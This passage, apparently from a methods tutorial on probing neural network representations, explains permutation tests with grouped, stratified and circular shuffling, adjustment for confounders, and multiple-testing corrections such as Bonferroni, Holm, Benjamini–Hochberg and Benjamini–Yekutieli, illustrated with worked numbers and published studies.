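A random split of the questions put every subject in both the training and the test data. The probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.802, and none of 9,999 shuffles of the individual questions' labels matched it, giving p = 0.0001. Holding out whole subjects lowered macro-F1 to 0.574, and shuffling the labels of whole subjects then gave p = 0.228.

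The probe with p = 0.0001 did find real information in the activations, which encode the subject each question comes from. A probe trained on some anatomy questions can recognize others in the test data and assign them to the same group. But it has only memorized which group each of the 16 subjects belongs to, which doesn't help it classify questions from a new subject.

Both the split and the shuffle changed between the two versions. The change of split explains the whole drop in macro-F1, because shuffling doesn't affect the observed score, but the p-value depends on both. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, separated the two by splitting individual recordings at random but shuffling diagnoses by participant. One of their datasets contained smartphone voice recordings from 11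 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, at least 100 from each person. With shuffled diagnoses, the AUC still averaged about 0.95. Each person's shuffled diagnosis was the same in the training and test data, so the classifier could predict it by recognizing the person's voice.

The AUC for the real diagnoses fell in the middle of this null distribution. Compared with a chance level of 0.5, it would have looked like an almost perfect test for Parkinson's. In finger-tapping data, also from 22 people, the real AUC lay in the tail of the null distribution, so that classifier had learned something about the disease as well as how to recognize individuals. With more participants, the null distributions moved towards 0.5, since individuals are harder to recognize in a larger group.

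Splitting by recording is common. A review cited by Chaibub Neto and colleagues found it in 28 of 62 papers that used repeated measurements for diagnosis. The table shows the result of each combination when the diagnosis is not associated with the representation.

| Split by | Shuffle by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Recording | Recognition raises the real score but not the shuffled ones, so p-values are far too small |
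| Recording | Participant | Recognition raises both, so p-values are valid, but the score does not apply to new people |
| Participant | Recording | The real score is at chance on average, but the null distribution is too narrow, so p-values are too small |
| Participant | Participant | The score and the p-value are both sound |

### Shuffling within groups and shuffling whole groups

Labels sometimes vary within a group. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes two ways to shuffle data that come in blocks. Within-block shuffling exchanges labels only between rows in the same block. Whole-block shuffling swaps entire blocks and keeps the order inside each one.

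*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) uses both kinds of shuffle on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, cut into four-second segments. In one dataset, the label is whether a segment falls within a seizure. Every patient has segments of both kinds, so Zare shuffled the labels within each patient. In another, the label is the participant's diagnosis, so Zare shuffled the diagnoses among participants and gave all of a participant's segments the same shuffled diagnosis. Each test used 100 shuffles.

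| Label | Segments | People | Observed AUC | Shuffled AUC, mean ± standard deviation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or not | 9,712 | 23 | 0.793 | 0.502 ± 0.010 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | 13,170 | 65 | 0.836 | 0.503 ± 0.073 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 11,267 | 59 | 0.687 | 0.498 ± 0.090 | 0.0198 |

The null distributions for the diagnoses are seven to nine times as wide as the one for seizures, even though they come from more segments. An AUC of 0.60 would be about ten standard deviations above the null mean for seizures, but about 1.3 for Alzheimer's versus healthy. The tests used different data and networks, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

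Some data have groups within groups, such as twins within families. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, simulated nine families of four and tested for an association between two variables at the 0.05 level. Free shuffling gave 10.4% false positives when both variables ran strongly in families, 6.4% when both ran moderately in families, and about 5% when only one did. Shuffling that preserved the family structure gave about 5% in every case. Free shuffling therefore inflates the false-positive rate only when the label and the data are both clustered. A diagnosis copied onto 20 recordings is an extreme case of a clustered label.

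Winkler and colleagues then looked for associations between body size and the brain's outer layer in about 500 people from the Human Connectome Project, which recruited many twins and siblings. Free shuffling produced four small significant regions, even after correction across the whole brain. None remained significant when the shuffles preserved the family structure. Correcting for the six separate analyses as well would have eliminated these regions even with free shuffling. The same problem could affect the running example if the 200 people included siblings.

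Shuffling can also preserve which rows share a label and change only what the label is. Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, trained probes on 144 prompts, each of which presents evidence about a causal claim. The label is whether the evidence favors the claim, challenges it, leaves it unresolved or concerns a different claim. The prompts come in 18 groups of eight, each written from one scenario. For shuffle $b$ and scenario $s$, Kong and Li drew a random one-to-one mapping $\pi_{b,s}$ of the four labels onto themselves and applied it to every prompt in the group:

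$$y_i^{(b)} = \pi_{b,s(i)}(y_i)$$

Kong and Li remapped the labels separately within each scenario, so "favors" might become "challenges" throughout one scenario and "unresolved" throughout another. Prompts in a scenario that shared a label still share one, so any resemblance between them remains. The relabeling breaks the consistency of labels across scenarios, which a probe needs to work on new scenarios. Each scenario has 24 possible mappings, which gives about $7 \times 10^{24}$ combinations. Kong and Li refitted the probe after each relabeling and tested it on separate prompts with their true labels. In all three language models, none of 1,000 relabelings matched the observed accuracy.

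The shuffled units can be parts of the model, such as attention heads, instead of inputs. Attention heads pass information between words. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the heads that matter most for lying with those that matter most for agreeing with a user's errors. In one model with 208 heads, the two top-15 lists share 13 heads, when chance would give about one. Some overlap would be expected if the important heads for both behaviors tended to be in the same layers. The paper therefore shuffles heads only within their layer, and the overlap remains significant in all eight models tested this way.

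### Labels that change gradually in time or space

Even when a label varies within a recording, its values in neighboring rows may not be independent. A seizure often spans several consecutive four-second segments, and neighboring segments resemble one another, but Zare's within-patient shuffle moves each segment's label separately. The null distribution's standard deviation of 0.010 is therefore probably too small, although an AUC of 0.793 would likely remain significant even if the distribution were much wider.

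One alternative is a *circular shift*, which slides the whole series of labels along the recording by a random number of steps and moves any labels that run off the end back to the start. This keeps every run of equal labels intact except where the two ends meet. A series of 200 time points has only 200 such shifts, including the original, and the shortest ones barely change the alignment.

Circular shifts assume that the recording has the same statistical properties from beginning to end. If the label and the activations both drift steadily, every shift interrupts the label's drift with a jump. The real alignment then tends to score highest, even if the label and activations are otherwise unrelated. A researcher with several recordings of equal length can instead swap whole label series between them, so that any drift all the recordings share raises the shuffled scores too.

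When inputs have positions on a map, such as satellite images labeled with local rainfall, the researcher can shift the whole grid of labels in a similar way, or generate random label maps as smooth as the real one. These methods are approximate, because a shifted or artificial map is rarely exactly as likely as the real one under the null hypothesis.

### Confounders

A *confounder* is a variable associated with both the label and the representation, such as the hospital where a scan was made, the patient's age or the length of a prompt. Free shuffling breaks the label's link with both the confounder and the representation. It therefore tests whether the representation predicts the label at all, including through the confounder, but researchers usually want to know whether it does so apart from the confounder.

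*Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* demonstrates this with brain scans from two sites. A classifier distinguished patients with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from controls with 77% accuracy within one site and 72% within the other. When all the patients came from one site and all the controls from the other, accuracy was 100%. Recognizing the site was enough to reach that accuracy, because one site's controls could also be distinguished from the other's with 100% accuracy.

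Real datasets are often less extreme. Suppose that in the running example, hospital A contributed 80 patients and 20 controls, hospital B contributed 20 patients and 80 controls, and the representation encodes the hospital but nothing about the disease. A probe that predicts "patient" for everyone at A and "control" for everyone at B is right for 160 of the 200 people, or 80%. Shuffling the labels freely across both hospitals gives an accuracy of about 50%, so the p-value is 0.001.

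To fix this, the researcher shuffles diagnoses only among people at the same hospital. Every shuffle then leaves 80 diagnoses at A and 20 at B, and the probe still scores about 80%, so the result is no longer significant. With several confounders, the researcher shuffles within each combination of their levels. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) gives the example of three age bands and two genders, which make six groups, or *strata*.

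For a feature $X$, a label $Y$ and a confounder $A$, the total covariance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y \mid A)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(E[X \mid A],\, E[Y \mid A]\big)$$

Shuffling within strata makes the association among people with the same value of the confounder average out to zero, but leaves the association that comes from differences between strata unchanged. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) gives a formal result of this kind.

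*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) also uses the average of the within-stratum null distribution to measure how much a classifier has learned from the confounder. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) objects that shuffled labels still depend partly on the true ones. The two hospitals show why this matters. Suppose now that the representation encodes the diagnosis perfectly and the hospital leaves no trace of its own. A patient at A keeps a "patient" label with probability 0.8, and one at B with probability 0.2. As 80 of the 100 patients are at A, a patient's shuffled label is "patient" with probability

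$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

The same holds for controls, so a probe can score 68% on the shuffled labels without any confounding in the representation. A null distribution above 50% therefore does not prove that the probe uses the hospital. The p-value remains valid, but the test loses some power.

Stratified shuffling also needs both labels in at least some strata. If each site has only patients or only controls, every shuffle returns the original labels and the p-value is 1. This is reasonable because such data cannot separate disease from site. A continuous confounder such as age has to be divided into bands. Narrower bands reduce the age differences within each band but leave fewer people to exchange labels.

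*Residualizing* avoids the bands. The researcher uses regression to predict each activation from the confounders and keeps only the remainder:

$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i - \hat{B} z_i$$

where $z_i$ contains the confounders for input $i$ and $\hat{B}$ the coefficients, estimated on the training data only. Its main weakness is that it usually removes only what a linear formula can predict. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* applied ComBat, a related method that adjusts for differences between sites in mean and variance. A linear classifier's accuracy at naming which of nine sites a scan came from fell from 94% to 29%, but a nonlinear one's fell only from 90% to 64%.

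Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad had a similar problem with prompt length in their main experiment, which compared eight knowledge subjects with eight reasoning subjects. For OLMo, the knowledge prompts averaged 179 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the reasoning prompts 135. Regressing out length and five other prompt features left significant results in four of the five models. In a set of ten subjects from a harder benchmark, the same adjustment removed every significant result. When they regressed out 64 components of the prompts' character patterns, a probe could still identify which of the 16 subjects a question came from using what remained, with a macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.96, where chance is 0.06.

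Residualizing can also remove too much. If reasoning questions are short because of what makes them reasoning questions, regressing out length discards part of the signal. Residualizing also does not make a free shuffle valid, because any trace of the confounder left in the activations can still raise the real score but not the shuffled ones. A researcher who residualizes for hospital should therefore still shuffle within hospitals.

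### Fewer units allow fewer shuffles

Shuffling larger units leaves fewer distinct arrangements. Sixteen subjects can form two labeled groups of eight in

$$\binom{16}{8} = 12{,}870$$

ways, few enough for Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad to run them all. The p-value is then simply the share of all arrangements, including the real one, that score at least as high as the real one does. Swapping the names of the two groups leaves macro-F1 unchanged, so every score occurs at least twice and the smallest possible p-value is 2/12,870.

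| Units in each group | Distinct labelings | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00016 |

With three participants in each group, no result can reach the 0.05 level, however many recordings there are. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad ran a pilot with four subjects in each group and obtained the smallest possible p-value, 0.029, which was above their cut-off of 0.01. For the ten participants with 20 recordings each, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0079, which is low enough for a single label but not for a Bonferroni correction over 100 labels.

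Restricted shuffling can also reduce power. Winkler and colleagues tested this on independent data, where free shuffling was also valid. With 15 observations in five blocks of three, shuffling only within blocks allows 7,776 arrangements, and power fell from 48% to 35%. Shuffling only whole blocks allows 120, and power fell from 45% to 38%. Allowing both gives 933,120 arrangements, and power barely changed. With the family structure of 518 people from the Human Connectome Project, power fell by about one percentage point. A researcher who has data from hundreds of people and is unsure whether siblings matter can therefore restrict shuffling by family structure and lose little power.

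## Uncorrected and corrected p-values

A well-chosen shuffle gives a valid p-value for one label. A researcher who tests 100 labels has 100 p-values and needs a rule for deciding which count as findings. The right rule depends on which errors the researcher wants to limit and which tests should be corrected together.

### Three error rates

Suppose a researcher tests $m$ labels, of which $m_0$ have no association with the representation. Let $R$ be the observed number of significant labels and $V$ the unknown number of those that are false positives.

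The *per-test error rate* is the probability that a given label with no association comes out significant. A p-value cut-off of 0.05 keeps it at 5% or less, however many labels there are. This rate is relevant to someone who was interested in one particular label before seeing any results.

The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests:

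$$\mathrm{FWER} = P(V \ge 1)$$

Controlling the family-wise error rate at 5% means that, in at least 95% of studies, every label reported as significant is really associated with the representation. This is useful when a single wrong label would be expensive, for instance because each reported label leads to a clinical trial.

The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the significant labels:

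$$\mathrm{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right]$$

The maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when nothing is significant. In *Lecture 23* of a university statistics course, Balakrishnan (2019) gives the example of testing 1,000 genes for association with a disease and finding 100 with p-values below 0.01. Chance alone would produce at most about 10 of these, so about 90 of the 100 genes are probably real discoveries. A laboratory that can follow up 100 genes may accept a tenth of its effort going to false leads.

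The share $V/R$ is at most 1, and it is zero when there are no false positives, so the FDR is never larger than the FWER. Any procedure that controls the FWER therefore also controls the FDR. The two rates are equal when no label has a real association, because every discovery is then false.

### Four procedures applied to ten p-values

Suppose ten labels have these p-values, in increasing order:

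0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.024, 0.041, 0.049, 0.20, 0.45, 0.80

Without correction, seven are significant at the 0.05 level.

With ten tests, the *Bonferroni* threshold is $0.05/10 = 0.005$, and two labels meet it. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the FWER is at most $m_0 \times \alpha/m \le \alpha$. This holds under any dependence between the tests. Balakrishnan also describes the Šidák correction, which uses $1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/m}$ and assumes independence. For ten tests its threshold is 0.0051, so assuming independence raises the threshold very little.

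*Holm's procedure* relaxes the threshold after each significant result. It compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Balakrishnan motivates it with five p-values: 0.7, 0.02 and three zeros. The three zeros are certainly real effects, so only two tests remain in doubt, and the threshold for 0.02 is $0.05/2 = 0.025$ instead of Bonferroni's 0.01. In the ten-label example, 0.001 and 0.004 pass, but 0.012 is above $0.05/8 = 0.00625$, so Holm also gives two significant labels.

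Holm's procedure controls the FWER. When it reaches the first of the $m_0$ labels with no association, at least $m_0$ labels remain to be tested, including that one, so the threshold is at most $\alpha/m_0$. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the $m_0$ null p-values to be at or below $\alpha/m_0$, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. Holm's thresholds are never lower than Bonferroni's and the procedure needs no additional assumptions, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni.

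The *Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure* controls the FDR. Write $p_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th smallest p-value. The researcher finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,\alpha$$

and declares the labels with the $i$ smallest p-values significant. The reasoning resembles the gene example. With a cut-off of $t$, chance produces at most $mt$ false positives on average. If $i$ labels pass, the estimated false share is $mt/i$, and BH picks the most generous cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below $\alpha$. At a cut-off of 0.024, five labels pass and chance would produce at most 0.24, an estimated share of 4.8%. At 0.049, seven pass and the estimate is 7%, which is too high. BH therefore gives five significant labels.

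The search has to start from the largest p-value. If the third p-value were 0.017 instead of 0.012, it would exceed its own threshold of 0.015 but still be significant because the fifth p-value meets its threshold.

The *Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY) procedure* controls the FDR under any dependence between the tests. It works like BH but divides every threshold by

$$c(m) = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$$

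which is 2.93 for ten tests and 5.19 for 100. Only the smallest p-value passes.

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | BH threshold | BY threshold | BH-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 | 0.048 |
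| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.049 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 | 0.80 |

The last column contains *BH-adjusted p-values*, which papers often report in place of thresholds:

$$\tilde{p}_{(i)} = \min_{j \ge i} \frac{m\, p_{(j)}}{j}$$

A label's adjusted p-value is the lowest FDR level at which BH would call the label significant, so a label is significant at an FDR level of 0.05 exactly when its adjusted value is 0.05 or less. The adjusted value is not the probability that the label is a false positive. The labels with the largest p-values on a BH list are usually more likely to be false positives than the list as a whole.

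| Rule | Error rate it controls | Dependence allowed | Significant labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Per test | Any | 7 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | FDR | Independence or positive dependence | 5 |
| Holm | FWER | Any | 2 |
| Bonferroni | FWER | Any | 2 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | FDR | Any | 1 |

BY can give fewer discoveries than Bonferroni, even though Bonferroni controls a stricter error rate. BY's threshold for the smallest p-value is Bonferroni's divided by $c(m)$, and it exceeds Bonferroni's only at ranks above $c(m)$, which with 100 labels means from the sixth rank onward. A researcher who expects only a few discoveries and does not trust BH's assumptions may therefore do better with Holm, which also controls the FDR.

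### Adding labels to the family

Now suppose the ten labels belong to the running example's set of 100, and the other 90 have no association with the representation. Null p-values tend to spread evenly between 0 and 1, so let those 90 labels have p-values of 0.011, 0.022 and so on up to 0.989. The BH threshold for the smallest p-value is then 0.0005, so 0.001 fails. The second smallest, 0.004, has a threshold of 0.001 and also fails. Eleven p-values are below 0.05, but the threshold at rank 11 is 0.0055. No rank passes, so all five discoveries disappear, even though their p-values have not changed. The smallest adjusted p-value rises from 0.010 to 0.10.

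Adding labels that are easy to predict, such as a patient's sex or the hospital's scanner, can also make weaker results significant under BH. If the researcher adds 20 such labels with p-values close to zero, the label with p = 0.041 moves to rank 26 of 30. Its threshold rises to 0.043, so it becomes significant. This cannot happen with Bonferroni, whose threshold only falls as the family grows.

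### Correlated labels

When the p-values are independent, BH keeps the FDR at or below $(m_0/m)\,\alpha$. The same bound holds under *positive regression dependence*, which roughly requires that a larger p-value for a null label never makes large p-values for the other labels less likely. One-sided tests on normally distributed scores satisfy this condition if no two scores are negatively correlated.

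Probe scores often come close to meeting the positive-dependence condition. A linear probe that predicts a depression score can predict a well-being score by flipping the sign of its weights, so two strongly correlated labels tend to have similar held-out scores even if the correlation is negative. This makes positive dependence plausible for most sets of labels, but it does not prove that the exact condition holds.

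Even when BH's guarantee holds, it applies to an average over many hypothetical studies, and correlation makes individual studies vary widely around that average. In the earlier example, 100 null labels gave five expected false positives. For one-sided tests with normally distributed scores, the number of false positives has a standard deviation of 2.2 if the scores are independent and 10 if every pair of scores correlates at 0.5. With that correlation, about 44% of studies have no false positives, compared with 0.6% under independence, and about 7% have 20 or more.

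With BH correction, at most 5% of these studies would report anything, but one that did could report many labels at once. If the labels overlap, a long list of discoveries is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because ten questionnaires that all measure low mood, for example, are closer to one test than to ten.

When labels are correlated, the Bonferroni correction still controls the family-wise error rate, but its threshold is stricter than necessary. If 100 labels were copies of one another, a threshold of 0.05 would be sufficient, but the Bonferroni threshold would still be 0.0005. The maximum-statistic test avoids much of this excess strictness by comparing each observed score with the best score across all labels after each shuffle.

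### Which tests belong to one family

All the corrections depend on which tests the researcher counts together. Balakrishnan points out that the number of tests in this group has no natural upper limit, since a journal's editor might want a 5% error rate across all the articles in the journal, or even across a whole field. In practice, researchers usually correct across the tests that support one claim.

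In the running example, a researcher who probes 12 layers for 100 labels runs 1,200 tests. The table shows three ways to apply the Bonferroni correction. The last column gives the chance of at least one false positive anywhere in the study if all 1,200 tests are null and independent. The layers of a real model resemble one another, which would lower the chance in the second and third rows.

| Family | Tests per family | Bonferroni threshold | Chance of any false positive in the study |
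|---|---|---|---|
| All layers and labels together | 1,200 | 0.00004 | 5% |
| Each layer separately | 100 | 0.0005 | 45% |
| Each label separately | 12 | 0.0042 | 99% |

Correcting p-values within each label is reasonable for testing whether any layer encodes one particular diagnosis, but it is not enough if a paper tests all 100 labels and reports the significant ones. Correcting within each layer is also not enough if the paper then reports the layer with the most discoveries.

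Grouping the labels can also change which ones are significant without changing how many. Suppose five of the ten labels in the example are psychiatric, with p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.018, 0.041 and 0.049, and the other five are cognitive, with 0.012, 0.024, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80. If the researcher applies BH to each group separately, all five psychiatric labels are significant, because the largest p-value is below 0.05. None of the cognitive labels are, because each p-value is above its BH threshold, including 0.012 (threshold 0.01) and 0.024 (threshold 0.02). Applying BH to all ten labels together also gives five significant labels, but they include the cognitive labels at 0.012 and 0.024 instead of the psychiatric labels at 0.041 and 0.049.

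Both versions are valid if the researcher fixed the groups beforehand, but validity is no longer guaranteed if they tried several groupings and kept the most convenient one.

In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) treated each question as a separate family of tests. They showed pictures of written words to 14 image networks and tested, among other things, whether a word's representation was closer to that of a synonym or of a competing word. After Holm correction across the 14 networks, none favored synonyms over antonyms. In a separate analysis, they applied Holm across the 13 pretrained networks. For agreement between the image networks and text or speech models, they applied BH within each of two measures. Their tables give uncorrected p-values, so readers can correct across a larger family if they prefer.

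Their main table uses a looser rule, underlining a score if it exceeds that of an untrained network by more than two standard errors, with no correction for multiple comparisons. Thirteen networks and six measures make 78 comparisons, so about two would pass by chance if training made no difference. This matters little for the largest effects. In one network, for example, the capital was among the ten words nearest to the country's name for 60% of countries, compared with 2% in the untrained network.

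Hai and Li declared two families of tests in their study of demographic information in language models. One consists of the 216 tests that varied the share of sentences mentioning a group. Under their wider null distribution, 162 of these tests were significant before correction, 159 after BH and 109 after Bonferroni. The two corrections differ this much because most of the tests were significant, which raised BH's cut-off to about 0.037, compared with 0.0002 for Bonferroni. Many of the tests were easy, which helped the harder ones pass BH. For example, probes detected all four attributes in all six models when 30% of sentences mentioned a group. In the other family, every significant result remained significant even after Bonferroni.

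### Subsets chosen after the correction

FDR control applies to the whole list of discoveries, not to subsets that a researcher picks out later. Suppose 50 of the 100 labels are body measurements that the representation encodes strongly, and the other 50 are psychiatric scores with no association. If the tests are independent, BH at the 0.05 level has an FDR of 2.5%. On average it declares about 51 labels significant, including 1.3 psychiatric ones.

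A paper about mental health might discuss only those psychiatric discoveries, all of which are false. The chance of at least one such discovery is about 73%. It would have been 5% if the researcher had treated the psychiatric labels as a separate family from the start.

An FWER procedure does not have this problem. If the full list contains no false positives, neither does any part of it.

### Families in a study of body scans

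In *Self-supervised DXA representations encode multi-system disease risk, biological aging and heritability*, Sasson, Levine and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 11,540 scans from an Israeli cohort. The scans use low-dose X-rays to measure bone density and body composition. They then froze the network, joined its 384-number representations of the bone and soft-tissue images, and fitted linear probes for diseases and biomarkers in the Israeli cohort and for diseases in a British cohort.

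They applied BH at the 0.05 level separately to each group of related questions, not to the whole study. In the first five rows of the table, they tested whether the representation predicts better than the scanner's standard measurements, not whether it predicts at all.

| Question | Tests | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers, Israeli cohort | 8 | 5 better |
| Existing diseases, Israeli cohort | 37 | 12 better, 1 worse |
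| Existing diseases, British cohort | 28 | 9 better, 1 worse |
| Groups of diseases by organ system, Israeli cohort | 13 | 6 better |
| Later diseases and deaths, British cohort | 20 | 9 better |
| Change in apparent age after starting a drug | 35 | 2 |

Another family of 54 tests compared disease prevalence within each sex between the people whose scans looked oldest for their age and those whose scans looked youngest.

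These families are sensible, since each corresponds to a separate claim. But the disease results depend heavily on the choice of BH, because of how Sasson and colleagues calculated the p-values. They split the participants at random ten times, scored both models on each split, and compared the ten pairs of scores with a signed-rank test. The smallest possible two-sided p-value, reached when one model wins on all ten splits, is $2/2^{10} = 0.00195$. With 37 diseases, Bonferroni and Holm both require a p-value of 0.00135 or less before any disease counts as significant, so neither could have found one. BH can, as long as at least two diseases have the smallest possible p-value.

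A more serious problem is that the ten splits reuse the same people, so they are not independent observations. The p-values are therefore likely too small, as Hai and Li's were when they treated five splits as independent. BH assumes each p-value is valid, so it cannot correct for this.

Sasson and colleagues then single out anxiety, hyperthyroidism and anemia because doctors do not usually connect them with body composition. The FDR guarantees for the two disease lists do not extend to these three. A better argument for them is that the representation improved prediction of all three in both cohorts, which consist of different people.

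The drug analysis shows how much an adjusted p-value can depend on the size of the test family. After 11 women began hormone replacement therapy, their scans looked on average 2.7 years younger relative to their real age, with an adjusted p-value of 0.034. This is the number of tests, 35, multiplied by 0.00098, the smallest p-value a two-sided signed-rank test can give for 11 people. With 52 tests and no further strong results among the extra 17, the adjusted value would have been 0.051. Merging the drug tests with the 54 disease comparisons would probably have lowered the adjusted value, because at least 33 of those comparisons were significant.

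Sasson and colleagues also searched for genetic variants associated with the representation, which they had reduced to 20 principal components. They used the usual threshold for genetic studies, $5 \times 10^{-8}$, which is roughly a Bonferroni correction for a million independent variants. But for each variant they took the smallest p-value across the 20 components, which gave it 20 chances of a false positive instead of one. Dividing the threshold by 20 to correct for this would make it $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$.

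Twelve of the 20 components had at least one significant variant at the usual threshold, and ten would at the stricter one. The strongest result, with a p-value of $2.5 \times 10^{-35}$, is far below both thresholds. The stricter threshold matters more for the 18 genetic regions that reached significance only with this representation, since some of them may have passed the usual threshold narrowly.

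### What happens without correction

The best-known demonstration comes from brain imaging. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal significantly predicted the emotional content. The analysis tested each of the scan's many small volumes, called voxels, without correcting for the number of tests. No real effect was possible, so every significant voxel was a false positive.

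*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and calculated the principal components of each layer. They then correlated every component with whether the review was positive or negative, and made a grid of layers and components, coloring each cell with a p-value below 0.05. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to meet that threshold. Colored cells are scattered across the grid, but the researchers do not expect them to survive Bonferroni or BH correction.

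This demonstration is less clean than the salmon. A network with random weights has learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depend on the words in the sentence, and some words are more common in positive reviews. A colored cell may therefore reflect a weak but real association rather than chance, and probes on random networks can score above chance even after correction.

Hai and Li also measured the effect of skipping correction in their simulations on random noise. They grouped the tests into families of 24, one for each pair of model and attribute. Without correction, and with the standard formula for the null distribution, 83% to 95% of the families contained at least one false positive.

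Multiple testing explains most of this, but not all. With 24 independent tests and a true per-test error rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false positive would be 71%. But Hai and Li found that the formula's actual per-test error rate was 6.7% to 11.0%, which would raise that chance to between 81% and 94%. After they widened the null distribution and applied Bonferroni correction, at most 3% of families had a false positive in the settings they simulated 1,000 times.

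Both changes were necessary. Bonferroni correction for 24 tests uses a threshold of 0.0021, which is far out in the tail of the null distribution. A small error in the distribution's width matters much more there than at 0.05. If the true standard deviation is 1.25 times the assumed one, which is typical of what Hai and Li measured, about 1.1% of null tests pass this threshold instead of 0.21%. The FWER is then about 23%, even though the researcher applied the correction properly.

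### Uncorrected values in exploratory work

Some researchers argue against correcting p-values in a first look at the data. Correction reduces false positives, but missing real associations may matter more when a study is only looking for leads. In the worked example, Bonferroni correction removes five of the seven labels that were significant without it, and some of those five may be real associations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which otherwise calls for stricter statistics, exempts exploratory work from its framework because such work generates hypotheses instead of testing them.

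Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, make a related argument about images of brain activity. Researchers usually blank out every region that fails the corrected threshold, which can lead readers to assume that nothing happened there. In one dataset from an attention task, the usual image shows a single active region on the right side of the brain. When Taylor and colleagues also showed the weaker results, a similar but fainter response appeared on the left. A reader who saw only the first image would wrongly conclude that the activity was limited to the right side. Hiding weak results also makes studies look more contradictory than they are, since an effect may fall just above the threshold in one study and just below it in another.

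This is a good argument for publishing all the results, but not for calling the uncorrected ones significant. Taylor and colleagues keep the corrected threshold, outlining the regions that pass it and showing the others more faintly as the evidence gets weaker. The equivalent for probing is a table of all 100 labels with their scores, uncorrected p-values and adjusted p-values.

Readers also need to know how many labels the researcher tested. If the labels are independent and unrelated to the representation, testing ten of them would almost never produce seven or more p-values below 0.05, while testing 100 would do so in about 23% of studies. If a paper lists seven "exploratory" findings without giving the total number of labels tested, readers can't tell these situations apart.

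A researcher can also test the leads on new data. In the earlier example with ten real associations among 100 labels and power of 0.6, an uncorrected screen produces about six real leads and 4.5 false ones. The follow-up tests only about ten labels, so its Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 instead of 0.0005. On average, about 0.02 false leads would pass. But with another 200 people, each real association would have only about a 25% chance of passing, so the follow-up needs a larger sample than the screen.

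## Number of shuffles, joint shuffling and the choice of layer

Correcting for many labels requires very small p-values, which a permutation test can produce only with many shuffles. But if the researcher shuffles all the labels together and compares each observed score with the best score in each shuffle, a few hundred shuffles can be enough even for thousands of tests. The same comparison corrects for picking the best of several layers.

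### How many shuffles a correction needs

With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which a label gets when none of its shuffled scores reaches the observed one. The BH procedure declares $k$ of $m$ labels significant only if the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $kq/m$, where $q$ is the FDR level. No p-value can be below the floor, so

$$\frac{1}{B+1} \le \frac{kq}{m}, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad k \ge \frac{m}{q(B+1)}$$

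BH therefore declares at least this many labels significant, or none. For 100 labels at $q = 0.05$, 99 shuffles give a smallest possible p-value of 0.01, and 20 labels must reach it before any is significant. If fewer than 20 do, more labels need small p-values, for example 40 at 0.02 or less. A researcher with ten real associations would almost certainly find nothing, however strong those associations were.

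| Shuffles | Smallest p-value | Shortest possible BH list, 100 labels | Shortest possible BH list, 100 labels at 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 20 | 240 |
| 499 | 0.002 | 4 | 48 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 2 | 24 |
| 1,999 | 0.0005 | 1 | 12 |
| 23,999 | 0.00004 | 1 | 1 |

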